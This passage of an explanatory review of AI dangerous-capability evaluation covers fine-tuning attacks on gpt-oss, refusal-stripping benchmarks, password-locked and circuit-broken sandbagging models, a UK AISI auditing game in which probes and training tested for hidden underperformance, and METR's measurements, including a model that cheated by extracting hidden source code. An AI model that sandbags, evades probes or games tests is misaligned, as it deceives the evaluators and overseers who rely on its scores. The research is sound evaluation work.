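Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain, even after fine-tuning with the company's best tools. This conclusion relied heavily on the comparison with o3. If o3 is below High, and fine-tuned gpt-oss is on the whole weaker than o3, then fine-tuned gpt-oss should also be below High.

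METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Several concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR, this was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline, so a great deal depended on it. OpenAI responded by adding training data more similar to the test and checking the results more carefully.

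METR was less satisfied about the threshold. OpenAI told it that there were "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but would not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore see how well the fine-tuned model did, but not how well it would have had to do to stop the release, and making the training more like an attack would not change that.

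OpenAI could do little after releasing the weights, so it also put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what gpt-oss would add to existing technology. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

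OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. Because the study compares gpt-oss at close to its worst with rivals that were not pushed as far, it probably exaggerates how far ahead gpt-oss is. For OpenAI's decision, that error is on the side of caution. But nobody learned how dangerous the rivals could be made, and a fine-tuned Kimi K2 could be more dangerous than any model in the study.

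Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing each release with what is already available. Each open model could be only slightly more capable than the last, but over several releases their capabilities could pass the High threshold. The researchers therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute capability as well.

### Tampering tests since gpt-oss

Few developers of open models have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey that first circulated in 2025, names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model its contributors knew of whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. Other developers may have reported such tests since. But if the argument from attackers is right, these tests should be routine for open models, and they weren't when the survey was written.

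In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, most of them small, to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched over the training settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

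The condition about general knowledge is there because training can make a model willing to answer any question about weapons but unable to answer well. When the researchers dropped the condition, the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59 percent to 18 percent on the knowledge test.

TamperBench is good evidence that people can strip the refusals from open models, and preliminary runs on two larger models gave similar results. It doesn't measure whether tampering gives a model new dangerous skills, which is harder and was the goal of OpenAI's imagined attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts some tampering attacks at minutes of work and tens of dollars, while OpenAI's attacker had a seven-figure budget for the harder task.

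A fine-tuning test resembles a real attack only if the tester tries about as hard as the attacker would, and the benchmark also gives an idea of how much that effort matters. Against a weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, a defense called Booster looked excellent, with a harmfulness score of 0.07 compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. Against a full-strength attack, every model protected by either of the two defenses in that experiment scored 0.82 or higher, however the researchers tuned the defenses. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that inventors of defenses often claim resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while independent attackers have confirmed only several hundred. Developers who attack their own models may be similarly lenient, perhaps unintentionally.

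### Why fine-tune a model that nobody else can?

Most attackers can only send prompts to a closed model. So far the argument gives testers no reason to do more than that themselves.

Evaluators can't try every prompt. There are more possible strings of twenty tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) than particles in the known universe, and an outsider may find one that the evaluators missed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy from safety engineering, where engineers test a building under a heavier load than they expect it to carry. Evaluators could likewise attack a model with fine-tuning, which is stronger than anything most users could do, and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract.

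To find out whether this works, the researchers needed models with hidden knowledge. They took a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove selected knowledge and leave the rest. In this case the selected knowledge was biology that could help with weapons as well as with medicine. They saved versions at different stages and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that worked through prompts and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights.

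The original model answered 70 percent of the biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it answered 26 percent, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised that to only 28 percent, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, yet they recovered more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that left the model otherwise usable. A single step recovered over 25 points for six of the eight methods. One method, TAR, resisted the attacks but left the model barely able to write fluently. Whether such short training restores knowledge or teaches it again is disputed, but the attackers an evaluator worries about can get the knowledge either way.

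Che and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning predicts what prompt attacks can extract, which matters for closed models. They compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks on each model with the best of five prompt attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that only team members affiliated with the institute had seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So a tester who had fine-tuned these models would seldom have underestimated what an unfamiliar prompt could extract.

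Milder tampering, by pruning the network or fine-tuning it on harmless text, recovered less knowledge but tended to work on the same models as the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

This is a decent case for fine-tuning closed models, but it has limits. The institute's prompt beat fine-tuning on five of the 65 models, so the fine-tuning estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 descend from one small model, which makes them much less informative than 65 unrelated models would be. The researchers had also hidden the knowledge themselves and tested for it with multiple-choice questions. That is very different from a large model failing at a complicated cyberattack because it loses track of the task. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that fine-tuning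 may add almost nothing in such a case. If so, it can hardly serve as a cautious estimate of what a better scaffold would add.

### Attackers the test leaves out

Some attackers have more than seven figures to spend, but METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives an example, excluded from OpenAI's threat model, in which whoever does the retraining needs no bad intentions. A biology start-up might do major retraining for its own research and then publish the improved weights. An attacker could start from those weights without the start-up's money or expertise.

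Time seems to me the more serious problem, and a developer can't solve it by spending more on the test. Once gpt-oss is public, every new training method, dataset and scaffold adds to what an attacker could do to it, but the test covers only what OpenAI tried in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues list possible improvements to their attack, including larger and more varied training data, better scaffolds, and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Since gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it handled tools and time badly, a better scaffold could plausibly help.

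Developers can repeat the tests as methods improve, but if the score rises too far, they can restrict access only if the model is closed. A test of an open model therefore has to cover future attackers, which fine-tuning with today's methods can't do. The developer has to forecast how far the score will rise or leave a margin for the increase.

Fine-tuning loses some of its advantage over internal evidence here, because both require a guess about the future. The probe that found 41 flaws might even be a weak but useful warning that a better scaffold could take the invented model well past ten.

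If someone steals a closed model's weights, they can fine-tune it as they could an open model. A group able to steal the weights from a major AI company probably also has the resources to fine-tune them, so a tester who has used only prompts and tools hasn't tested what that group could do. The developer can reasonably reply that its security makes theft unlikely, but that argument depends on the security, and the test results add no support to it.

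Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so their customers can fine-tune a model without stealing it. Providers screen the training data, but Hossain and colleagues point to research in which disguised data got past such screening and still taught the model harmful behavior. Where a company offers this service, fine-tuning is again a realistic option for an ordinary attacker.

### When there is no attacker

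Everything so far concerns human-bounding elicitation, which aims to put an upper limit on what people could get out of a model. The testers stand in for the attackers, so the quality of the test depends mainly on whether they are at least as skilled and well equipped. A hundred full-time specialists probably outmatch a lone terrorist but may not outmatch a state.

Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to put an upper bound on what the model itself might do when situations it meets in use bring out dangerous behavior. Suppose a company lets a model write much of its software and worries that the model will plant security flaws on its own initiative. The company might fine-tune a copy to plant flaws as skillfully as possible and check whether its reviewers catch them. But it can't justify this method by saying that an attacker would do the same, because no outsider is going to retrain the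 model.

It would have to show instead that the fine-tuned copy is at least as good at planting flaws as the original would be in real use. That is a claim about how training works, and it could be false for mundane reasons. For example, the original might plant flaws in a way that nobody thought to demonstrate. If the original is underperforming on purpose, training also has to overcome that.

The same training run can serve both purposes, but confidence in it for one purpose doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. OpenAI's researchers did roughly what a rich and competent attacker would do to gpt-oss, which is a reason to take their scores seriously. The company with the coding model has no attacker to imitate, so it needs another reason to believe that its fine-tuned copy is a fair substitute for the original. Evidence from inside the two models might be relevant to that.

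## What happened when testers had both kinds of evidence?

Researchers use password-locked models to check how much of a hidden skill fine-tuning recovers. The first such experiments used only behavioral methods. In December 2025 a larger group published one in which the testers also had probes, so they had both kinds of evidence about the same models.

### How little training it took

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. This hid the models' ability to write code, solve mathematics problems, explain what was wrong with faulty code, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned the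 locked models on correct solutions, without using the password.

On tasks that required a long written answer, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. The researchers attribute this difference to how little information a multiple-choice answer contains, which means the model learns less from each example and can memorize it more easily.

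The researchers also locked a model on both code and mathematics, and training it on only one of them improved both. This worked fairly well even when each subject had its own password. The result helps evaluators because they can't write demonstrations for every dangerous task they worry about.

Training didn't always recover the model's full performance, though. On the code explanations, the model never matched its performance with the password, no matter how many reference answers it was trained on, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. Training it on answers from the strong model whose ability it was hiding nearly closed the gap, but a real tester wouldn't have those answers.

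Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem. When the researchers trained the locked models on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level, however many solutions the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions from such a test. The problem will grow as models become better at a task than the people and models that could demonstrate it.

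A tester who has no demonstrations can still train the model by rewarding correct answers. This reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations. It did much worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely answered mathematics problems correctly, which left few correct answers to reward.

These locks may have been superficial, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning finished models. To check, they trained tiny models on a toy task and the lock together from the start. Those models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still not many. On two of the four main tasks, even training a locked model on the weak model's own bad answers slightly raised its score, so almost any training may have loosened some of the locks. The researchers consider this effect too small to explain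 their main findings.

### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the locks more robust in *The Elicitation Game* by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal representations of chosen material. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary of the results, fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden capabilities, but steering the model's activations, a method that relies on the model's internals, no longer worked on the circuit-broken models.

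A retest has made this less clear-cut. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when a model underperformed. They then trained a small number of new parameters on those heads alone, again without the password. The table shows each approach's percentage accuracy on "base" models and on "instruct" models, which have had further training to follow instructions.

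| Approach | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary prompting method | 57.8 | 51.4 | 60.8 | 28.1 |
| Best ordinary fine-tuning method | 39.2 | 21.5 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Training guided by activations | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did badly and the guided training did much better. But putting a few worked examples in the prompt (top row) did about as well as the guided training or better, so the results are not a clear win for internal evidence. An evaluator who tried both prompting and fine-tuning and kept the higher score would have missed something substantial only on the last model, where the guided training led by about five points. That lead is uncertain, because results on that model varied from run to run by about six points for the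 guided training and eleven for the best ordinary fine-tuning.

The benchmarks in this study are multiple-choice, the format in which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations, which may be why fine-tuning struggled. The guided method seems steadier. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to do badly on MMLU, full fine-tuning brought its score back to 64 percent on average, but results varied by 19 points between runs. Guided training brought it to 70 percent and varied by about one point. In every case the researchers used activations to decide where to train and judged the outcome by the benchmark score.

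### A game with five models

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI safety research organization FAR.AI set a harder problem. A "red team" prepared five models, some of which underperformed on some tests. A team of three or four testers then had to determine which models were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

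Two of the five models underperformed, Cedar on a wide range of tests and Oak only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The red team had trained both to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like a weaker model's real mistakes. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, but the red team had made them odd in ways that might look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the answer options before choosing one, and Oak had the same habits. Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small model padded out to look like a large one, so its results were puzzlingly poor for its apparent size.

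Besides the hacking exercises, the tests covered multi-step reasoning, code completion, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The testers could compare each model with a small reference model they knew was benign. They couldn't compare the five models with one another, because a real evaluator often has only one untrusted model.

The testers gave each model a credence, their percentage confidence that it was sandbagging. To win outright, they had to give both underperforming models at least 90 percent and all the benign ones no more than 50. They also had to submit evidence for every accusation. A referee had to score that evidence at least 4 out of 7 for legibility, so a correct accusation based on a number nobody could interpret would not have been enough.

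In an easier practice round of 40 person-hours, the testers had done fairly well. By reading transcripts, they caught one underperforming model making mistakes that were hard to explain as accidents, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. They gave another underperformer a 49 percent chance of being one, and they accused no benign model. But the practice models had no distracting habits, and the red team had put little effort into winning.

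### 160 hours without training

In the first phase of the real game, the testers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes. They then got another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. The table shows their overall credences after each phase.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
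|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the testers had classified only Oak correctly, and that was partly luck. They were most confident that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning test, at 92 percent, but it wasn't sandbagging there. They gave 75 percent for the hacking exercises, where it was. They also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had nearly reversed the two groups, though their credences were probably more extreme than their real beliefs because the rules rewarded high numbers.

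Most of these verdicts came from prompting. The testers added sixteen instructions to the tests, including psalms, orders to do badly and a request to answer as the physicist Richard Feynman. They reasoned that a psalm shouldn't make a benign model better at science, so a model that improved after reading one was probably hiding some of its ability. But benign models did improve, sometimes after text that had nothing to do with the task. Different models also responded to different prompts, which made the reference model a poor guide to what was normal. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the reference model did. The only useful result was Oak's eight-point rise on the hacking exercises.

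The transcripts were no better. An AI agent that the testers used to search for suspicious patterns cited Baobab's science score of 49.9 percent as a possible sign that the model had deliberately calibrated its score, because it was so close to half. The testers suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, which is how a weak model behaves. They never found a convincing sign of sandbagging in Cedar's transcripts.

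### The probes on Cedar

The testers also had evidence from inside Cedar, and it was largely correct. To train probes for deception, they had told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, given it true or false statements, and fitted a classifier to the difference in its activations. They then applied the classifier to the model's activations during the tests.

On many of the tests, Cedar's deception scores were higher than its scores in ordinary conversation and higher than the reference model's, both in the middle of the network and at its last layer. No other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, the researchers used Cedar's password and found that its scores were significantly lower when it was performing normally, even after accounting for which questions it had answered correctly.

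The testers nonetheless gave Cedar a credence of 25 percent. They had tried the probes on statements left out of the training, and had checked that the scores rose when they told a model to sandbag. But they still weren't sure, with good reason, what the probes were detecting. On Baobab and Oak, the probes reacted to the double negatives and the repeated answer options, as the red team had expected. The testers could see this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores also looked high, because the testers had used too few conversations as a baseline. The final-layer probe on Oak produced a pattern that nobody could interpret and failed the check with deliberate sandbagging, so the testers rightly ignored it. Even Cedar's deception scores were baffling in tic-tac-toe, where they tended to be higher when it played well.

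Taylor and colleagues think the testers would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied on the probes. They probably still wouldn't have won, because the probes could not catch Oak and gave false alarms on Baobab. It was reasonable not to accuse a model on this evidence alone. Giving the prompting results so much more weight is harder to defend, because prompting also produced false alarms, the testers had no principled way to separate suspicious gains from innocent ones, and no prompting result was as good as the Cedar result. The testers seem to have held the internal evidence to a stricter standard than the behavioral evidence.

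### One demonstration

In phase two, the testers could train each model on up to sixteen demonstrations that a stronger model had written for each test. They used just one, hoping that so little training would restore a sandbagging model's performance without improving a benign one much. They picked a transcript in which Claude solved a problem that the model had struggled with, trained on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best.

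Cedar improved sharply, and most on the tests where it had been holding back most. On every test for which the testers had a demonstration, it scored higher than it had with its password. The training also carried over to other tests. Training on a single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. The testers' credence rose to 96 percent.

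The probes had suggested the same conclusion weeks earlier, but testers couldn't tell from a probe score what it measured or whether Cedar could do any better. Once Cedar had done better, the only open question was why it had scored lower before.

That doubt is serious because benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the testers kept accusing it. The reference model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test, and it gained as much on that part when trained on a coding problem instead. In tic-tac-toe, most models got close to a perfect score after one demonstration. The opponent always made the same moves, so a model could copy the game it had seen. Keeping the best-scoring version of each model would also have slightly inflated the gains of both benign and sandbagging models.

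The testers now had two of the five right, Cedar and Maple. They ran out of time before they could train Yew. Taylor and colleagues think that training it would probably have made the testers less suspicious of it.

The testers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals dropped to nearly zero, but the training recovered no hidden performance, and most scores fell. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden performance this way, often with training examples much closer to the test. The low-refusal versions that OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on may therefore do nothing about quiet underperformance.

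### How Oak got away

On Oak, training access made the testers less accurate. They had no time to set up training on tasks that require tools, including the hacking exercises, so they trained Oak on reasoning and coding problems and checked whether it got better at hacking. It didn't, and they cut their credence from 93 percent to 49 percent.

Cedar would have failed that check, because it was underperforming almost everywhere and training on one test tended to restore its performance on the others. Oak was already doing its best on reasoning and coding, so training on them had no underperformance to correct. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen recovery spread between subjects, but in their main experiments the model was also underperforming on the subject they trained on. An evaluator who can't train on the dangerous task and uses a harmless one instead could make the same mistake with any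 model that underperforms only on certain tasks.

After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by 35 points. This would probably have persuaded the testers, though the researchers already knew by then which model was guilty. It would also have given the wrong idea of how much Oak was hiding, because its password was worth only 13 points. Oak's scores on the exercises show where the rest came from:

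- 28 percent as the testers received it
- 41 percent with the password
- 56 percent for the original model, before the red team changed it
- about 63 percent after training on one demonstration

So the red team's work had lowered the model's score by another 15 points that the password didn't restore, and the demonstration raised it to about 7 points above where it had started. For sandbagging, the password result shows how much Oak was concealing. The 63 is the figure to use for judging how dangerous Oak could be if an attacker could train it.

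The researchers tried more internal methods after the game. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found active features in Cedar and Oak whose labels related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features don't necessarily indicate sandbagging, since the most active feature in the original model during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, and that model wasn't sandbagging. The researchers couldn't agree on whether the testers would have benefited from this evidence.

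### How far to generalize

The game gives evaluators good reason to trust training on the task they care about, at least for locks like these. It gives them little reason to trust prompting or transcripts when a model imitates a weaker one. The testers should have trusted the probes more than they did on Cedar, though not enough to accuse a model on probe evidence alone. These results don't favor behavioral evidence in general, since the methods that misled the testers most were behavioral.

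None of the numbers should be read as an error rate, because Taylor and colleagues had one team of testers and ten models, counting the practice round, and every underperforming model was made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Testers with years of experience using probes might have believed the result on Cedar. With a few more days, this team might have caught Oak and cleared Yew, which would have made the final score four out of five.

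The models are also artificial, which could make either kind of evidence look better or worse than it would in practice. The red team trained them directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out when and how to do it, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. It might also be harder to unlock than Cedar was. Cedar may have had little notion that it was underperforming on purpose, and probes might work better on a model that was more aware of doing so. On the other hand, the rules barred the red team from training models specifically to defeat probes, which earlier research had shown to be possible. The game also didn't test whether a model could resist the training itself.

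The tests also had clear right answers. None involved planning a research project, where it would be harder to recognize underperformance and to write a perfect demonstration.

### Removing underperformance without detecting it

The testers lost a game that required them to detect sandbagging, even though they had a method that was very good at removing underperformance. One demonstration of the right task recovered the full hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak. To remove underperformance, an evaluator only has to make sure that no model ends up below its real level. It does no harm if a benign model improves too, because the evaluator gets a better estimate of what that model can do. But an evaluator who is trying to detect sandbagging has to explain why a model improved, and may wrongly accuse any benign model that did.

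Suppose an evaluator trains 100 models, of which ten are sandbagging. All ten gain at least 10 points, but so do 18 of the 90 benign ones. The share of improved models that were sandbagging is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 18} \approx 0.36$$

The evaluator has corrected every score, yet would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of the models if they accused all those that improved. (The figures are invented. The game was far too small to supply real ones.)

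Removal is usually enough for a capability threshold. The invented model with the fifty hacking exercises solved only two more after training on demonstrations. If it had a lock like Oak's, the training would probably have raised its score much more. The developer can therefore use the model's score of ten without determining what the probe found.

Detecting sandbagging still matters for other decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a shorter account of the game, points out that a sandbagging model may be deceptive in other ways. Correcting its hacking score would not fix those. A developer would presumably want to know why a model had underperformed on purpose before trusting it with anything important, but would have no cause for alarm if the model had just needed a better demonstration.

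Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into routinely training models on the tested task during dangerous capability evaluations, with better internal methods as a second safeguard. Developers would do most of this work, and outside testers with only black-box access would be limited to the methods that led this team to recommend Cedar.

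## Why are task results easier to check?

People outside a testing team can check a result by judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion or by running the test again. Defenders of task results can claim that both are easier than with probe scores, but they need separate arguments for legibility and reproducibility, because a result may be easy to understand but impossible to repeat, or repeatable but meaningless to the person who has to act on it.

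### What a minister has to accept

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

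Suppose a government minister has to decide what to do about this. She has to trust AISI's account of the ten attempts. She also has to accept that the simulated network is enough like the ones she worries about, and that real attackers could give a model the same help, including network access and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. None of this requires her to know how a language model works. Her own security staff may be better able than AISI to judge whether the simulation resembles their network.

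AISI makes its result easier to check by listing what the simulation leaves out. The simulation has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access, but can't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Now suppose AISI had instead trained probes to detect knowledge of network intrusion, and had reported a score of 0.8 for Mythos Preview and 0.5 for an older model. The minister would have to accept that:

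- the probes detect knowledge of intrusion and not something that tends to accompany it, such as technical vocabulary
- they work as well on new text as on their training examples
- the two scores are comparable, although each model needs its own probe
- the model can use whatever the probe detects to carry out an attack

Even then, she would still have to ask whether the attack would work on a real network. An adviser could explain the four extra assumptions to her, but she couldn't check them herself. Such a score would probably also have been weak evidence in the auditing game, where a referee had to be able to understand the evidence for an accusation.

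### Easy to read and easy to misread

The Mythos result is easy to understand, but readers can still misinterpret it. The Decoder reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, but this doesn't establish that the model had become twice as good. If both versions had a 45 percent chance of success on each attempt, three or fewer successes in ten would happen about a quarter of the time, and so would six or more. AISI similarly warns in its research on token budgets for hacking tests that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely.

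Failures can mislead too. The version that AISI tested in April could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary IT systems, and AISI did not conclude from the failure that industrial equipment was safe from it. The newer version completed that simulation as well.

People also often misunderstand METR's time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. In a clarification METR (2026) published in January, one of the measure's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision. Some also think it measures how long a model can work alone. Even the correct definition can mislead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert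 between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

So legibility is a real but limited advantage. It gives the minister assumptions she can question, but she may still question the wrong ones.

### METR's procedure

To repeat a task test, another team has to know what the original testers did each time the model failed. METR tried to write this down in its 2024 guidelines for eliciting capabilities. Under these guidelines, testers improve the model's training, prompts and tools on a development set of tasks, then measure the result on a separate test set. They sort the failures into three kinds.

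| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do about it on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Let the failure stand, having tried to fix that kind on the development set |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and let the remaining failures stand |

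The choice between these options can decide the result. The invented model with a command line solved 5 of the 50 hacking exercises and refused another 18, which count as spurious failures. If the testers rerun the exercises with the low-refusal version, the model scores 8. If they count each refusal as a success, it scores 23, which is above the threshold of 20. Counting refusals as successes is the more cautious option, but two teams could both follow the guidelines and reach opposite verdicts, so readers need to know which option a team chose.

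The guidelines also describe warning signs. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 in repeated attempts at a ten-point task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may sometimes crash. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers fitted their methods too closely to the practice tasks. Testers may exclude or repeat runs with spurious failures, but if this significantly lowers the total score, METR treats it as evidence of gaming.

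A third party can then read the transcripts from the test set and check that the testers have explained every failure and had a legitimate reason to accept it. In a final report, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, METR would like another team to try to disprove these claims.

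When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In an overview of the wider collection, METR called the material a "beta" and warned that testers who misclassify failures could get a score that is too high or too low.

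METR now uses much of this scheme to measure time horizons. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. They look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores. METR also publishes its analysis code and data. But its description of this process doesn't include a third party who reads the transcripts or a final declaration, the two steps that would have let outsiders check the testers' judgment.

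### The same models, measured twice

METR (2026) repeated some of its own measurements when it replaced Vivaria, its in-house software for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It compared the two on the same tasks with five models.

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | With Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
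| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The models stayed in the same order, but two of the five estimates moved by about a third. The estimates were already very uncertain, with a range of 104 to 1,285 minutes for Opus 4.5 with Vivaria. When METR also revised its set of tasks, the changes ranged from a 57 percent drop for one version of GPT-4 to a 55 percent rise for GPT-5. METR was repeating its own work, and a team that had to start from a written description would probably have gotten results further from the originals.

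Scaffolds matter less than one might expect, at least once a developer has trained a model to work as an agent. In 2024 METR found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success on a set of agent tasks from 5 to 30 percent, while METR's work on prompts and tools added only eight points, which could have been due to chance. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, and found no significant difference for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

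The token budget matters more in hacking tests. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent when testers raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens. AISI found that models could solve about 8 percent of the tasks in its narrower hacking suite only with 10 million tokens or more. A team that repeated the Mythos test on a tenth of the budget would probably get a weaker result. But a budget is easy to publish and easy to match for anyone who can afford it. The agent's design isn't secret either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes it as a standard loop of acting and observing, with ordinary hacking tools, and explains that the testers scored progress by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones.

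### When the model cheats

METR's (2026) time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it scored cheating attempts. In its June tests, METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

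The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a human expert needs for it, and β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. METR can estimate h well only if it has enough tasks both shorter and longer than h, but as METR (2026) explained in March, none of its roughly 230 tasks takes longer than 30 hours. The figure of 270 hours therefore comes from extending the curve to tasks nine times as long as any that Sol attempted.

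METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

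This result counts against the view that task tests produce firm numbers. Readers can still see why the measurement failed and disagree about how to fix it. Someone worried about hacking, for example, might argue that finding hidden source code is exactly the skill to measure. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest fixing a task and running it again if its code has a clear bug. That would be better than any of the three ways of counting, at least where a bug made the cheating possible.

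### When the test is wrong

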